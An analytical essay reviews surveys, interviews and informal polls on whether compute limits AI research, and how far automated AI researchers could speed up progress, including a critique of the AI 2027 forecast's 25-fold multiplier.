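It's odd that the same group put talent far ahead of everything else for their own projects but put more researchers last for the future of the field. Perhaps they wanted better colleagues rather than more of them. They may also have thought of "better algorithms" as something talented people produce, in which case the 53% partly reflects the value they placed on talent. Either way, the factor that limits a respondent's own project can be quite different from the one they think drives the field.

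The ten-year forecast has about five and a half years left, and it's hard to say what would prove it wrong. Respondents rated each factor separately, so the 40% figure doesn't predict how much of the progress will come from compute. CSET's reasoning for a smaller role is easier to check. *AI and Compute* had extended the same steep trend that the 2018 survey asked about. Musser said that, on that trend, training a single model would cost as much by 2026 as the whole US economy produces in a year. Growth therefore had to slow, and either AI progress would slow with it or researchers would have to find more efficient methods.

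Growth slowed, as described earlier, but remained very fast. Heavy users also still want more compute. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research at Nvidia, told Fortune (2026) that his team's main complaint was wanting more GPUs. Nvidia makes the chips, so it should be better able than other companies to spare some for its researchers.

None of this shows that the 53% who expected algorithms to drive progress were wrong. Compute and algorithms have both improved since 2022, and growth in one is not evidence of how much the other contributed. The two answers also overlap, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. Someone who credits algorithms may also be crediting experiment compute without realizing it. It would be a mistake to read the drop from 59% to 40% as evidence for a low compute elasticity.

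Wishful thinking probably played a part, too. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin quotes a passage from the full CSET report in which Musser and colleagues caution that researchers tend to find progress through sheer compute less interesting than progress that requires their own creativity. They describe the tendency of more compute to outperform more ingenuity as "a bitter lesson", an established phrase in the field. People whose careers depend on ingenuity have a reason to hope that this tendency will change.

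### Language researchers who couldn't run their experiments

In July 2021, a year before the CSET survey, Lee, Puerto and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced language models, for *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023). They emailed the members of the field's main scientific society, the Association for Computational Linguistics, and posted the survey on Twitter. Of the 312 respondents, 38.5% were students, 34.3% were academic postdocs and group leaders, and about a quarter were industry researchers.

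In the past year, 57.4% of respondents had been unable to run experiments important to one of their projects because they lacked computing resources, while 36.2% said this had not happened. This is compatible with CSET's result, despite the apparent conflict, because a single missed experiment was enough for a yes. Also, 43% of CSET's respondents had never rejected a project for lack of compute, which means 57% had done so at least occasionally, and CSET's sample covered all of AI rather than only language research.

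The main difference is that Lee and colleagues asked only about compute. They didn't ask a matching question about experiments that nobody had the time or skill to run. Perhaps even more people would have said yes to that question. Because the survey covered only one kind of shortage, it can't show which shortage is worst.

Lee and colleagues also asked how many GPUs each person had available, and the 229 people who gave a number reported about 11,200 in total. Fifteen people with more than 100 GPUs each accounted for 85.6% of the total, an average of about 640 per person, while 87.8% of those who answered had only 9.7% of the GPUs, or about five each. The total may count some GPUs more than once, because colleagues who share a cluster could each have reported all of it.

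Like CSET, Lee and colleagues found no clear divide between academia and industry. Researchers at large companies reported more GPUs than the other groups, but none of the comparisons between pairs of groups was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the groups have similar access, because the team compared averages, and when a handful of people hold most of the GPUs, averages vary so much between samples that even a big difference can fail the test. The survey was also open to anyone who saw it, and Lee and colleagues warn that the disparities are indicative and not representative.

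Responses from small companies support the self-selection explanation. Researchers there reported some of the lowest numbers of GPUs in the survey, yet they seemed to have the least trouble running their experiments. Presumably they, or their customers, had chosen work that suited their machines. Whether researchers say they lack compute depends on what they want to do as well as on how much compute they have, and their goals vary as much as their compute.

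### Academics with four GPUs

Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, asked academics in more detail what hardware they could use and for how long. They circulated the survey for three weeks in April 2024 by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic chat groups. Only 50 people from 35 institutions answered, about 60% of them PhD students.

The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or eight to sixteen for days. Most couldn't make up for the shortage by renting, since 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Existing machines weren't always available, and one respondent reported waiting two to three days to use one.

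Two thirds of the 50 respondents (66%) rated their access to GPUs at 3 or lower on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way. That group includes people with very different levels of access, because a 1 meant "I cannot run most experiments that I wish to", while a 3 meant that the person could run many of them, though not all.

These numbers may also help explain why academics in the CSET survey had spent much less on compute than industry researchers but reported a similar number of GPU-hours. Gelles and colleagues mention cheaper, slower GPUs as a possible explanation. Among the models that academics commonly use, Khandelwal and colleagues list the RTX 3090, a desktop card that cost $1,300 in 2024, and the A100, a data center chip that cost $19,000 and performs more than four times as many operations per second. If academics mostly used desktop cards and companies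 mostly used data center chips, companies would have had much more compute for the same number of GPU-hours.

Khandelwal and colleagues then tested what such hardware can do. Their main example was Pythia-1B, a small language model whose developers had trained it on 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. The team timed a few training steps on various machines and worked out how long a full run would take. With standard settings, four A100s would need 41 days, which is more than most academics could get. The team then searched through combinations of known techniques for saving memory and time. The best combination cut the run to 18 days, or 72 GPU-days, which is less than half the original compute.

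The techniques gave an average speedup of 4.3 times across the Pythia models that could run with standard settings. Nine of the 20 combinations of model and GPU type failed with standard settings, but all 20 worked with the best settings as long as the machine had more than one GPU.

This is a rare direct measurement of labor replacing compute. The 50 respondents were short of GPUs, but many may also have been short of the engineering knowledge to use their GPUs well, and both problems would appear as a lack of hardware in a survey about hardware. The measurement also helps explain why so many CSET respondents wanted to hire engineers. But a group that has found the best settings can't gain another factor of four by searching again, and the gap between four GPUs and the leading companies' clusters is far larger than a factor of four.

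### Newer surveys and the missing question

Neither Lee and colleagues nor Khandelwal and colleagues, who both published their full questionnaires, asked people how much more compute they would use if they could, or how much faster their work would go. Someone who rates their access at 2 out of 5 might be content with twice as many GPUs, or might want a thousand times as many. No survey of academics from 2025 or 2026 seems to have included these questions. In November 2026, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* still relied on the 2024 figures of four GPUs and 85% without a cloud budget.

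For *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 229 first authors and reviewed 6,517 papers on foundation models from 2022 to 2024. They found that more compute was associated with more citations, but found no strong link between compute and whether the research was academic or industrial. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reports the result stated in its title for papers from leading NLP conferences.

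Neither result gives an elasticity. Famous laboratories have more GPUs and more readers, so their papers would get more citations even if the extra GPUs went unused. And a paper that saves other researchers a lot of compute might get no more citations than one that reports a slightly higher benchmark score.

### What reviewers ask for

Some of the need for compute comes from peer reviewers, who may ask for more experiments before a conference accepts a paper, such as a test on a larger model or a comparison with another method. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 30.1% of respondents said reviewers had asked them for experiments they couldn't afford in the past three years, and 77 people said it had happened more than once. One of CSET's respondents complained that reviewers often reject papers for "limited experiments" when the experiments are limited by a lack of compute.

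Lee and colleagues also asked whether the criticism was justified, meaning that the smaller experiments hadn't supported the paper's main claims. Of those who answered, 65.9% said it was not justified. Researchers aren't neutral judges of reviews of their own papers, and some of the requests must have been fair, since a method that works on a small model can fail on a large one. But if even half of the complaints are right, a good deal of academic compute goes into satisfying reviewers rather than finding things out.

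About a third of respondents (34.3%) thought the community would often or always have valued their work more if they had had more computing resources, for instance by accepting a paper it had rejected. Most (83.7%) wanted reviewers to justify their requests for additional experiments.

Reviewers' standards depend on how much compute other groups have, which makes survey answers harder to use for forecasting. If most groups test their methods on models with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a group that can only manage a hundred million looks careless. If every group lost 90% of its compute, the standard would probably fall, and the same small experiment would be good enough. A researcher's answer about their own compute therefore reflects both the value of the experiments and the value of keeping up with other groups.

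Suppose a group's rate of publishing is proportional to *C*^*a* × (*C*/*M*)^*b*, where *C* is its own compute, *M* is the compute of a typical competitor, and *b* measures how much keeping up matters. If *a* and *b* are both 0.2, a group that loses 90% of its compute while its competitors lose none keeps 40% of its output. If every group loses 90%, *C*/*M* stays the same and each keeps 63%. A forecaster who asks individuals about a cut will get the 40% figure and infer an elasticity of 0.4, when the field's elasticity is 0.2.

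This works against the effect of copying between laboratories, described earlier. The values here are invented, and no one has tried to measure *b* in a survey. It is probably highest for students, who need publications to get a job and who, in the survey by Lee and colleagues, had the most trouble reproducing earlier results because they lacked compute.

Researchers at companies that keep their research secret don't have to please reviewers, but they still have to convince colleagues to include an idea in the next big training run. Those colleagues may also ask for a test at a larger scale, and they have a better reason to ask than reviewers do, because an idea that works only on small models could spoil a very expensive run.

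## Interviews with researchers at AI companies about compute as a bottleneck

A handful of companies employ the people whose answers matter most to a forecast. Surveys have reached few of these people, and several teams have interviewed some of them instead. Interviews produce far fewer answers than surveys, but they suit questions about takeoff because the interviewer can describe an unfamiliar situation at length and ask what would go wrong in it.

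### Thirty fast copies of every employee

In March 2024, Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) presents the results. The interviewers asked interviewees to imagine each person at their company replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much cognitive labor. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on additional chips.

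Each interviewee picked one of their past projects and estimated how much faster it would have gone in this scenario. They then estimated how long the leading companies would need in the same scenario to make several years of ordinary progress.

| Researcher | Past project | Ordinary progress and the time it would take | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% faster | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 or 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5 times; 2 to 2.5; 3 |
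| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps far more | 60 years in 3 | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years in 0.3; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 10 times; 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3 times; 5 to 10 |

Most of the five researchers named the running time of experiments as the main limit. Forethought summarizes the overall estimates as 2 to 20 times faster, although Researcher 1's three-year answer is 1.5 times. The researchers stressed how unsure they were. Their figures cover AI capabilities as a whole, including gains from bigger training runs on chips that arrive at the old pace, so software progress alone would have to speed up by more than the figures in the table.

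Three people gave answers for more than one period, and they disagreed about whether the speedup would shrink or grow. Researcher 4 expected the first three years of progress to take under four months and the next seven to take around three years, which is little more than twice today's pace. Researchers 1 and 5 expected the speedup to grow. The low end of Researcher 5's range can't be right, because if three years of progress take a year, ten years can't take a year as well. One interviewee thought returns would diminish once the copies had made the easy advances. Another expected a discovery as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and thought plentiful labor would bring it much sooner.

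### How far labor could stretch the chips

The interviewers also asked how the copies might get more out of the same compute. In the next table, the allocation figures apply to a whole project, and the other figures apply only to its experiments.

| Researcher | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible | Better allocation of chips and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
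| 1 | 30% faster | 15% | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 1.5 to 2 times | Less than for bugs | More than for bugs | About the same as for bugs |
| 3 | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 times | 10 to 100 times |
| 4 | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 5 times | "massively speeds things up" | "Doesn't matter very much" |
| 5 | 5% | 10% to 15% | 15% to 20% | 5% |

Some of this disagreement is about what counts as a "bug". The word can mean a coding error or an experiment that runs correctly but tests a misguided question. Avoiding the second kind would save much more compute.

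The disagreement about smaller experiments is factual. Companies already try ideas at small scale first, so the copies would gain only where people now run larger experiments than necessary. One interviewee warned that some methods work only at large scale. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers may not help GPT-2 even though it works for GPT-3 and GPT-4.

One interviewee thought that companies already use their GPUs very efficiently, especially for large experiments. Another thought that parts of a company do work of questionable value and that a workforce made up mostly of AIs could fix this. But the same person guessed that most progress comes from exceptional experiments, which companies run anyway.

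When combined, the researchers' estimates for individual improvements don't match their overall estimates. If the four savings were independent, Researcher 5's would make experiments at most 1.5 times as fast, but Researcher 5 expected overall progress to be 3 to 10 times as fast. Researcher 3's savings multiply to at least 400, compared with an overall estimate of 20. Researcher 2 also expected each of four technical improvements, such as better optimizers and cleverer data selection, to bring a doubling. Those alone multiply to 16, but Researcher 2's overall estimate was 3.3.

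A total could be smaller than the product of its parts because the savings overlap, or because a project spends time on things other than experiments. Researcher 5's answers are harder to explain. Most of that speedup might come from new ideas, which weren't on the list, or the overall figure might have been a separate guess. Either way, a forecaster who builds an estimate from the parts will get a very different answer from one who uses the totals, even though both rely on the same five people.

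### A bottleneck by assumption

Forethought acknowledges the study's limits. The team found all five interviewees through its own professional networks, and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The scenario is also artificial. A real company would use some of its new labor to get more chips, by earning money or by improving chip design. Its AI systems would be much better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Some fields, such as robotics, also need data from the physical world, which arrives slowly regardless of the number of researchers.

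The scenario also makes the main finding almost inevitable. With 900 times the labor and no extra chips for experiments, nearly anyone would name compute as the bottleneck, even someone who thinks labor is the bottleneck today. Only one reported remark, that experiments already wait in a backlog, is clearly about the present. The speedup figures are therefore much more informative than the fact that most people named compute.

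One interviewee was glad to hear that others expected a compute bottleneck, because "a software-only singularity just sounds terrifying". So at least this interviewee had apparently learned others' views before the interview ended. People who fear a fast takeoff also have a reason to hope that a chip shortage will prevent one.

### Interviews that left compute to the interviewees

For Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers, three of whom worked at large industry labs or had done so recently. The planned questions covered their daily work, which tasks AI might take over, and how to test AI systems on such tasks, but none were about compute.

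Three of the eight researchers brought up compute anyway, but their concern was different. AI agents need compute to run, and a company might prefer to use it for experiments and larger models. Forethought's scenario excluded this problem by giving the copies their own chips. A company could face both problems at once, with too few chips to run its AI researchers and too few to run the experiments they propose.

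The researchers' accounts of their daily work point more toward labor as the bottleneck. All eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming, and one estimated that debugging took about 70% of coding time. But another kept a big spreadsheet of planned experiments and when each was supposed to run. More chips would reduce this scheduling work, which records of researchers' hours would count as labor even though a shortage of compute creates it.

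*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), a larger and more recent study, is based on interviews with 25 of the 182 people invited, held in August and September 2025. Seven worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. The interviewers asked what might constrain automated AI research, without suggesting compute as an answer. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in 5.

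The 11 researchers who mentioned compute didn't all think it would prevent a fast takeoff. Some saw it as an engineering problem that companies would solve by building more, while others saw physical limits that might stop explosive growth. The 14 who didn't mention compute may have considered it unimportant or too obvious to mention. None of the planned questions covered the speedup with a given amount of labor or compute, so the study can't narrow the range of 2 to 20.

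Limited compute also came up in 10 interviews as a reason a company might not release an AI system that does research well, since the chips serving customers would be unavailable for research. A former employee of a leading company suggested that $100,000 of compute might be worth $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries. That is a reason to replace people with AI, but it's compatible with almost any view about experiments. A current scientist at a leading company said that human time is now "a very key constraint on progress" and that automation will remove it.

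Field and colleagues found that company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected it to require conceptual breakthroughs. The academics' doubts were thus largely about whether AI can have good ideas, a problem that more chips might not fix. The sample wasn't random, since ten of the 25 interviewees came through personal contacts or other interviewees' recommendations. Field alone devised the categories for sorting the answers.

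### A guess on a podcast

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024, Sholto Douglas, who worked on Google's Gemini models, called most labs "somewhat compute bound" and guessed that the Gemini program would go "maybe five times faster" with ten times the compute. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, called this an elasticity of 0.5, but the formula for *a* gives log10(5), or 0.70. Douglas also named taste as a limit, meaning judgment about which experiments are worth running. Trenton Bricken, who studied the inner workings of models at Anthropic, said in the same conversation that a big bottleneck for his team was talented engineers.

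Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, a 2025 essay by Jack Wiseman and Duncan McClements, quotes Douglas's guess to support the claim that AI companies have enough researchers but too little compute for experiments. The essay concludes that automated researchers will have a limited effect until they are better than the best people at predicting which experiments will work. Until then, it argues, a company should run no automated researchers, because they would take chips away from experiments.

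Douglas's number doesn't support that. If ten times the compute makes a research program only five times as fast, something besides compute matters too. Suppose the exponents are constant and add up to 1, so that labor's exponent is 0.30. A company would then do best to spend about 30% of its research budget on labor, human or artificial, even if the AI researchers were no better than the people. With 900 times the labor, research would be nearly eight times as fast, which is well within the range from Forethought's interviews.

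Douglas's single offhand guess is poor evidence. He was also talking about the whole Gemini program, which, if it had ten times the compute, would use it for bigger training runs too.

### The case for a ceiling

Participants in this dispute agree that scarce compute would slow automated research, but they disagree about whether research on a fixed stock of chips has a maximum speed and, if so, how high it is.

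The skeptics agree that better planning can reduce the compute experiments need, but only until the waste is gone. After that, more AI researchers would add very little. Ideas also get harder to find, so each advance needs more experiments than the last, and progress on the same chips would slow again.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an Epoch AI guest post by a member of a University of Chicago team, offers historical support for the skeptics' claim that only very large experiments matter. The team reviewed past algorithmic advances and found that the largest ones took a lot of compute to develop and validate. One of Owen's interviewees similarly said that frontier research involves methods that had never worked on small models.

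Davidson, who helped write up the 2024 interviews, replied in Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks. He objects to estimates from manufacturing and argues that labor and capital replace each other more easily in the long run than in the short run. Firms may need years to reorganize around a new mix of inputs, while fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganize a laboratory in days or weeks.

He also thinks the CES formula treats research as limited by its weakest part, when a company may have several routes to better AI and need only one of them to work. It could improve the software that lets a model plan and use tools, or have its models produce better training data. Skeptics can answer that the routes that need little compute might soon run out.

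Davidson puts ρ between −0.2 and 0 mainly because lower values imply ceilings on speed that he finds hard to believe. He considers a ceiling below 10 times today's speed implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, partly because of conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labor. He estimates a 10% to 40% chance that, within a year and despite any bottleneck, better software alone will have the same effect as at least 100,000 times more training compute.

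The five interviews give this only modest support. With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, 900 times the labor makes research about ten times as fast. Researcher 3 estimated a larger speedup, Researcher 4 estimated about the same for the first three years of progress, and Researcher 5 gave a range that reached it only at the top. The other two gave no estimate above 3.3 times. The comparison is rough because the formula describes software progress on fixed chips, but these answers don't make a low ceiling implausible.

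### The wish for more compute as evidence

A ceiling of 32 times today's speed follows from ρ = −0.2 only if the weights are equal, meaning that 1% more compute would now help as much as 1% more labor. Critics of the formula challenged this assumption in the discussion of Davidson's note. They imagined a company with today's chips and a single slow researcher. If that company assumed equal weights, it would conclude that unlimited labor could make it only a few times faster. Real companies with the same chips are already far beyond that limit. A forecaster therefore has to know how well balanced the inputs are today to calculate a ceiling. The critics argued that balance would be quite a coincidence, because compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and labor by only three or four.

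Davidson replied that the inputs do seem roughly balanced. He argued that more labor must still be worth a lot because companies pay top researchers very high salaries, and that more compute must be valuable too because researchers say they want it. The lone researcher, by contrast, couldn't even use the chips already in the building, so would have no reason to ask for more.

Davidson uses the self-report "we need more compute" in an unusual way, to work out where today's companies stand on the curve rather than as evidence that compute will cap progress. The self-report does rule out a company having almost no use for extra chips. But it can't show that the inputs are balanced, because people ask for more of anything that is useful and free to them, and companies generally don't charge researchers for GPUs.

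Even with the skeptics' value of ρ = −0.4, researchers' wish for more compute is weak evidence of how much extra labor could speed up research. At a company where compute and labor are balanced, unlimited labor could make research at most about 6 times as fast as it is today. At a company with 100 times as much compute for its labor, the limit is about 140 times. Doubling the second company's compute would still make its research 9% faster, so its researchers would surely ask for more compute too.

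High salaries are evidence that labor is scarce, but one participant in the discussion pointed out that pay can exceed the value of the research because a famous researcher also impresses investors.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares three imaginary companies, each with ten million H100-years of compute. SlowCorp has so many chips that it uses up its compute in about a week, while NormalCorp has a year and AutomatedCorp has 50 years. AutomatedCorp also has 50 times NormalCorp's staff, all world-class. If NormalCorp would make at least ten times as much progress as SlowCorp, AutomatedCorp should beat NormalCorp by a similar factor. The best guess given in the essay is about 20.

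The comparison is a good reply to the view that extra labor would be nearly worthless, since it would be odd if the benefits stopped at exactly the workforce's present size and speed. It is less convincing against the view that research approaches a ceiling gradually. SlowCorp also has a handicap unrelated to labor, because some training runs take longer than a week no matter how many chips are used.

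### A ceiling or only a slowdown

An answer such as "compute would be the bottleneck, and we'd go about ten times faster" fits both sides' models. With 900 times the labor, research goes about ten times faster in a model with equal weights and ρ = −0.2, which has a ceiling on speed, and also in a model with a constant compute elasticity (*a*) of 0.66, which has no ceiling. Every answer from 2 to 20 times faster fits a model without a ceiling, with *a* between 0.90 and 0.56. At equal weights, the same answers imply ceilings from 2 to roughly 20,000 times the current speed.

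Douglas's guess of "five times faster with ten times the compute" has the same problem. It fits a constant exponent of 0.70, which sets no maximum speedup. It also fits ρ = −0.2 with a weight of about 0.75 on compute, in which case unlimited labor could make research only about 4 times as fast.

The word "bottleneck" is therefore evidence of a slowdown, but not of a ceiling. All five of Forethought's interviewees agreed that 900 times the labor would yield much less than 900 times the speed. To get evidence of a ceiling, an interviewer would have to ask about at least two amounts of labor. The two models that agree on a speed of 10 with 900 times the labor give speeds of about 20 and 47 with 90,000 times. Interviewees might not be able to tell those apart either, but someone who expected almost no gain in speed from increasing labor from 900 to 90,000 times would be describing a ceiling.

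Forethought's questions about different time periods can't replace a question about a second amount of labor, because two other things change over time in that scenario. Compute keeps growing, which would raise any ceiling set by compute, and the easy ideas would run out. Researcher 4's speedup could therefore fade because the remaining ideas are harder, even if there is no ceiling, and Researcher 1's could grow because new chips keep raising a ceiling that does exist.

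Experiments could provide better evidence than more interviews. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes, among other tests, randomized compute budgets. If a company gave otherwise similar teams different numbers of GPUs, it could measure how much a shortage slows them. To look for a ceiling, it would also have to vary the amount of AI labor each team could use, over a range wide enough for the two models to make different predictions.

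## The polls on ten times more and ten times less compute in AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland had no experiment of this kind to draw on when they published the takeoff forecast for *AI 2027* in April 2025. They relied partly on two informal polls that asked researchers how their own work would go with much more or much less compute. They combined the answers with several guesses to estimate that AI able to replace a company's researchers would speed up software progress about 25 times.

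### How the forecast uses the 25

The 25 is the progress multiplier at a milestone called the superhuman AI researcher. Such an AI does the job of the best human AI researcher 30 times as fast, and the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers. The forecast starts earlier, when AI has mastered only the coding, and ends at superintelligence, which is AI vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

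For each step between milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would take with no AI help and no extra chips. They then divided this time by a multiplier that rises smoothly from one milestone to the next. For instance, they thought people would need about 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI vastly better than any human researcher. Because the multiplier rises from 25 to 250 during this step, the 19 years shrink to less than four months.

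### The two polls

A Twitter poll with 185 responses asked how much faster people's research would go with ten times the compute. Of the respondents, 25.6% said less than 20% faster, 36.8% said more than twice as fast, and the rest chose the option in between. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the median between 1.2 and 2 times the current speed, toward the high end. If the answers in the middle option were spread evenly, the median was about 1.7 times, which gives a compute elasticity of 0.23.

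The other poll, on Slack, reached six AI safety researchers. With ten times the compute, their median answer was 1.18 times the current speed. Nobody gave a specific figure above 1.3, but one person answered "more than 1.5". With a tenth of the compute, the median was 60% of the current speed. The forecast uses the Slack answers because it needed an estimate for a cut in compute, which the Twitter poll didn't ask about.

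With a tenth of the compute, one respondent expected to keep 20% of their speed, another a little under 50%, and two gave ranges of 50% to 90% and 75% to 90%. The remaining respondent expected no slowdown for theoretical research and half speed for empirical research. Kokotajlo and Lifland counted this as two answers, so the six answers seem to come from five people. Theoretical research needs few chips, so the answer about it is hardly relevant to an AI company's experiments. Without that answer, the median falls from 60% to 50%.

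The Slack medians imply an elasticity of 0.07 for the increase and 0.22 for the cut. The two are consistent, since researchers who already have enough chips for their current plans would lose more from a cut than they would gain from an increase. No single exponent fits both answers, but the CES formula does, with ρ at about −0.57 and a weight of about 0.12 on compute. With those values, unlimited labor could make research at most about 38 times as fast, whereas a constant exponent sets no limit. A curve through two medians from half a dozen people is poor evidence for a ceiling, but it shows that the choice of formula matters even before anyone adjusts the answers.

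### Why faster researchers have less compute

Kokotajlo and Lifland picture digital copies of the company's staff who work 30 times as fast on the same chips. They treat these researchers as having a thirtieth of the compute, so they need an estimate of how a cut in compute would affect researchers.

Suppose the company's chips can run one medium-sized experiment a day. A person gets a result every day, but a copy experiences 30 days for each calendar day, so it waits a month of its own time between results. An ordinary researcher at a company with a thirtieth of the chips would wait just as long. If that researcher works at 22% of normal speed, the copy also makes 22% of normal progress in each day it experiences. In one calendar day, it therefore makes 30 × 0.22 = 6.6 days' worth of progress, which Kokotajlo and Lifland round to 7. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*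 relies on the same exchange of time for compute when it compares SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp.

The exchange works only if experiments finish sooner on more chips. Someone who loses nine tenths of their chips can still run a five-minute test in five minutes if it is small enough. To a copy that thinks 30 times as fast, that wait is equivalent to two and a half hours, and extra chips may not shorten it. The poll respondents had no reason to consider such delays, so the 7 may be too high.

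The estimate of 7 also left out that AIs don't sleep or take breaks, which Kokotajlo and Lifland remembered only afterward. Counting this, AIs would arguably be 60 or 100 times as fast as people rather than 30. Lifland would therefore raise the 7 to about 10. Kokotajlo would keep it, partly because working around the clock is less valuable than thinking faster, and partly because the poll asked about a tenfold cut and he was willing to extend the answers to a thirtyfold cut but not to a hundredfold one. A constant exponent would have given about 12 for 60 times the speed and 16 for 100 times.

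### From 60% to 7

The 22% is not a poll result. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 60% to 40% because they thought the Slack group's work was less compute-intensive than that of the Twitter respondents, which might in turn need less compute than research at the leading companies. CSET's finding that heavy users of compute worry more about getting enough of it supports lowering the figure, but the size of the adjustment is a guess. They say so in the text, where they "speculate" about frontier researchers, but in their summary table they attribute the 40% to a survey.

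The extension from 40% to 22% contains an error. A footnote gives 0.22 as the result of 0.4^(log 30/log 10), but that formula assumes a constant exponent and gives 0.26, which makes the multiplier 7.7. The error matters much less than the step from 60% to 40%. Without that step, a thirtyfold cut in compute would leave 47% of the original speed, and the multiplier would be 14.

### From 7 to 26

The copies in this scenario match the original staff in number and range of ability. A superhuman AI researcher differs in both, so Kokotajlo and Lifland add three more factors to correct for this.

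AI 2027 multiplies by 3 because there would be 30 times as many AI researchers. The factor comes from brainstorming what the additional researchers could do on the same chips. They could watch every experiment and stop it once the next one seemed more worthwhile, put much more thought into each design, or work on theory and other areas that need few experiments. The 90% range for this factor is 1.5 to 6.

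A further factor of 2.5 covers ability, because every copy would be as good as the best human. This factor comes from another small survey, conducted between November 2024 and March 2025, in which Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind to compare two imaginary versions of their company. Everyone was as good as the company's best researcher in the first version and as good as its median researcher in the second. The median answer was that the first would make progress 6.25 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland took the square root, 2.5, which is half of the gain on a log scale, because a real company already employs some of its best people.

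The last factor lowers the result because copies of one excellent researcher share the same blind spots. Kokotajlo and Lifland "wildly guess" that this multiplies progress by between 0.28 and 0.95, though their table gives 0.25 as the lower end. The middle of the 0.28 to 0.95 range is about 0.5, and 7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.5 is about 26.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's 90% range for the result is 8 to 139. They give ranges for the three later factors but not for the 7. The table below shows how the result changes with different readings of the polls if the other factors stay the same. Only the first row is their own result.

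| Reading of the polls | Compute elasticity | Speedup from thinking 30 times faster | Final multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% speed with a tenth of the compute, extended to 22% | 0.43 | 7 | 26 |
| 40%, extended with a constant exponent | 0.40 | 7.7 | 29 |
| 50%, the Slack median without the theory answer | 0.30 | 11 | 40 |
| 60%, the Slack median | 0.22 | 14 | 52 |
| 20%, the lowest Slack answer | 0.70 | 2.8 | 10 |
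| 1.7 times the speed with ten times the compute, the approximate Twitter median | 0.23 | 14 | 51 |

The Twitter median and the Slack median for a cut in compute give almost the same result. That is partly luck, because they answer different questions, and the Slack group's answer about an increase in compute would give a final multiplier of 87. Still, taken at face value, the polls support a multiplier of around 50, which the forecasters reduced to 26 using their own judgment. The difference may be even larger than the table shows, because if compute matters less than the forecasters assumed, 30 times as many researchers should help more than threefold.

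I think AI 2027 was right to adjust the answers downward, since safety researchers on Slack don't represent the people who train the largest models well. But someone who finds 25 too high or too low is mainly disagreeing with the adjustment, so polling more of the same kind of people wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

### The same figure from the company interviews

Kokotajlo and Lifland also derived the multiplier from Forethought's interviews with five current or former company researchers, who imagined 30 copies of every colleague thinking 30 times as fast. The geometric mean of their estimates was about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled it because the interviewees had estimated overall progress, about half of which comes from larger training runs that wouldn't speed up. They then applied the same 2.5 for ability and got 24. They were surprised that this was so close to 26, and settled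 on 25.

| Step | From the polls | From the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone thinks 30 times as fast | 7 | 5, together with the next step |
| There are 30 times as many researchers | 3 | Included above |
| Convert overall progress to software progress | Not needed | 2 |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Copies are less diverse | About 0.5 | Not applied |
| Result | 26 | 24 |

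Both columns include the factor of 2.5, so its value doesn't affect whether the results match. If it were 5, both results would double. Without the ability and diversity factors, both calculations describe the same situation, a company with 30 fast copies of each employee. The polls and the brainstormed factor of 3 give a multiplier of 21, while the interviews give 10.

The two results are close because only the polls column includes the loss of diversity. That loss should apply to both, because the interviewees imagined copies of every colleague, with their different strengths, and replacing those with copies of the best researcher would lose just as much diversity as it does in the other calculation. The results are 26 and 12 if we include the loss in both, and about 52 and 25 if we leave it out.

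Other corrections would lower the interview result further. In Forethought's scenario, compute for experiments keeps growing, whereas the takeoff forecast holds it fixed, and some of the answers covered several years of growth. One of the five interviewees also estimated a 20-fold speedup. Without that estimate, the average is about 3.6, and the result before any correction for diversity would be 18 instead of 24. On the other hand, the interviewees were asked to take the lack of sleep into account, and the poll respondents weren't. Using Lifland's 10 instead of 7 would raise the poll result to about 37, further from the interview result.

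Without the ability and diversity factors, the polls would match the interviews only if researchers kept about 23% of their speed after a tenfold cut in compute, which is close to the lowest of the Slack answers. Perhaps company researchers are that dependent on compute, in which case the reduction from 60% to 40% was too small. But the mismatch could equally come from the factor of 3, which did not come from a survey.

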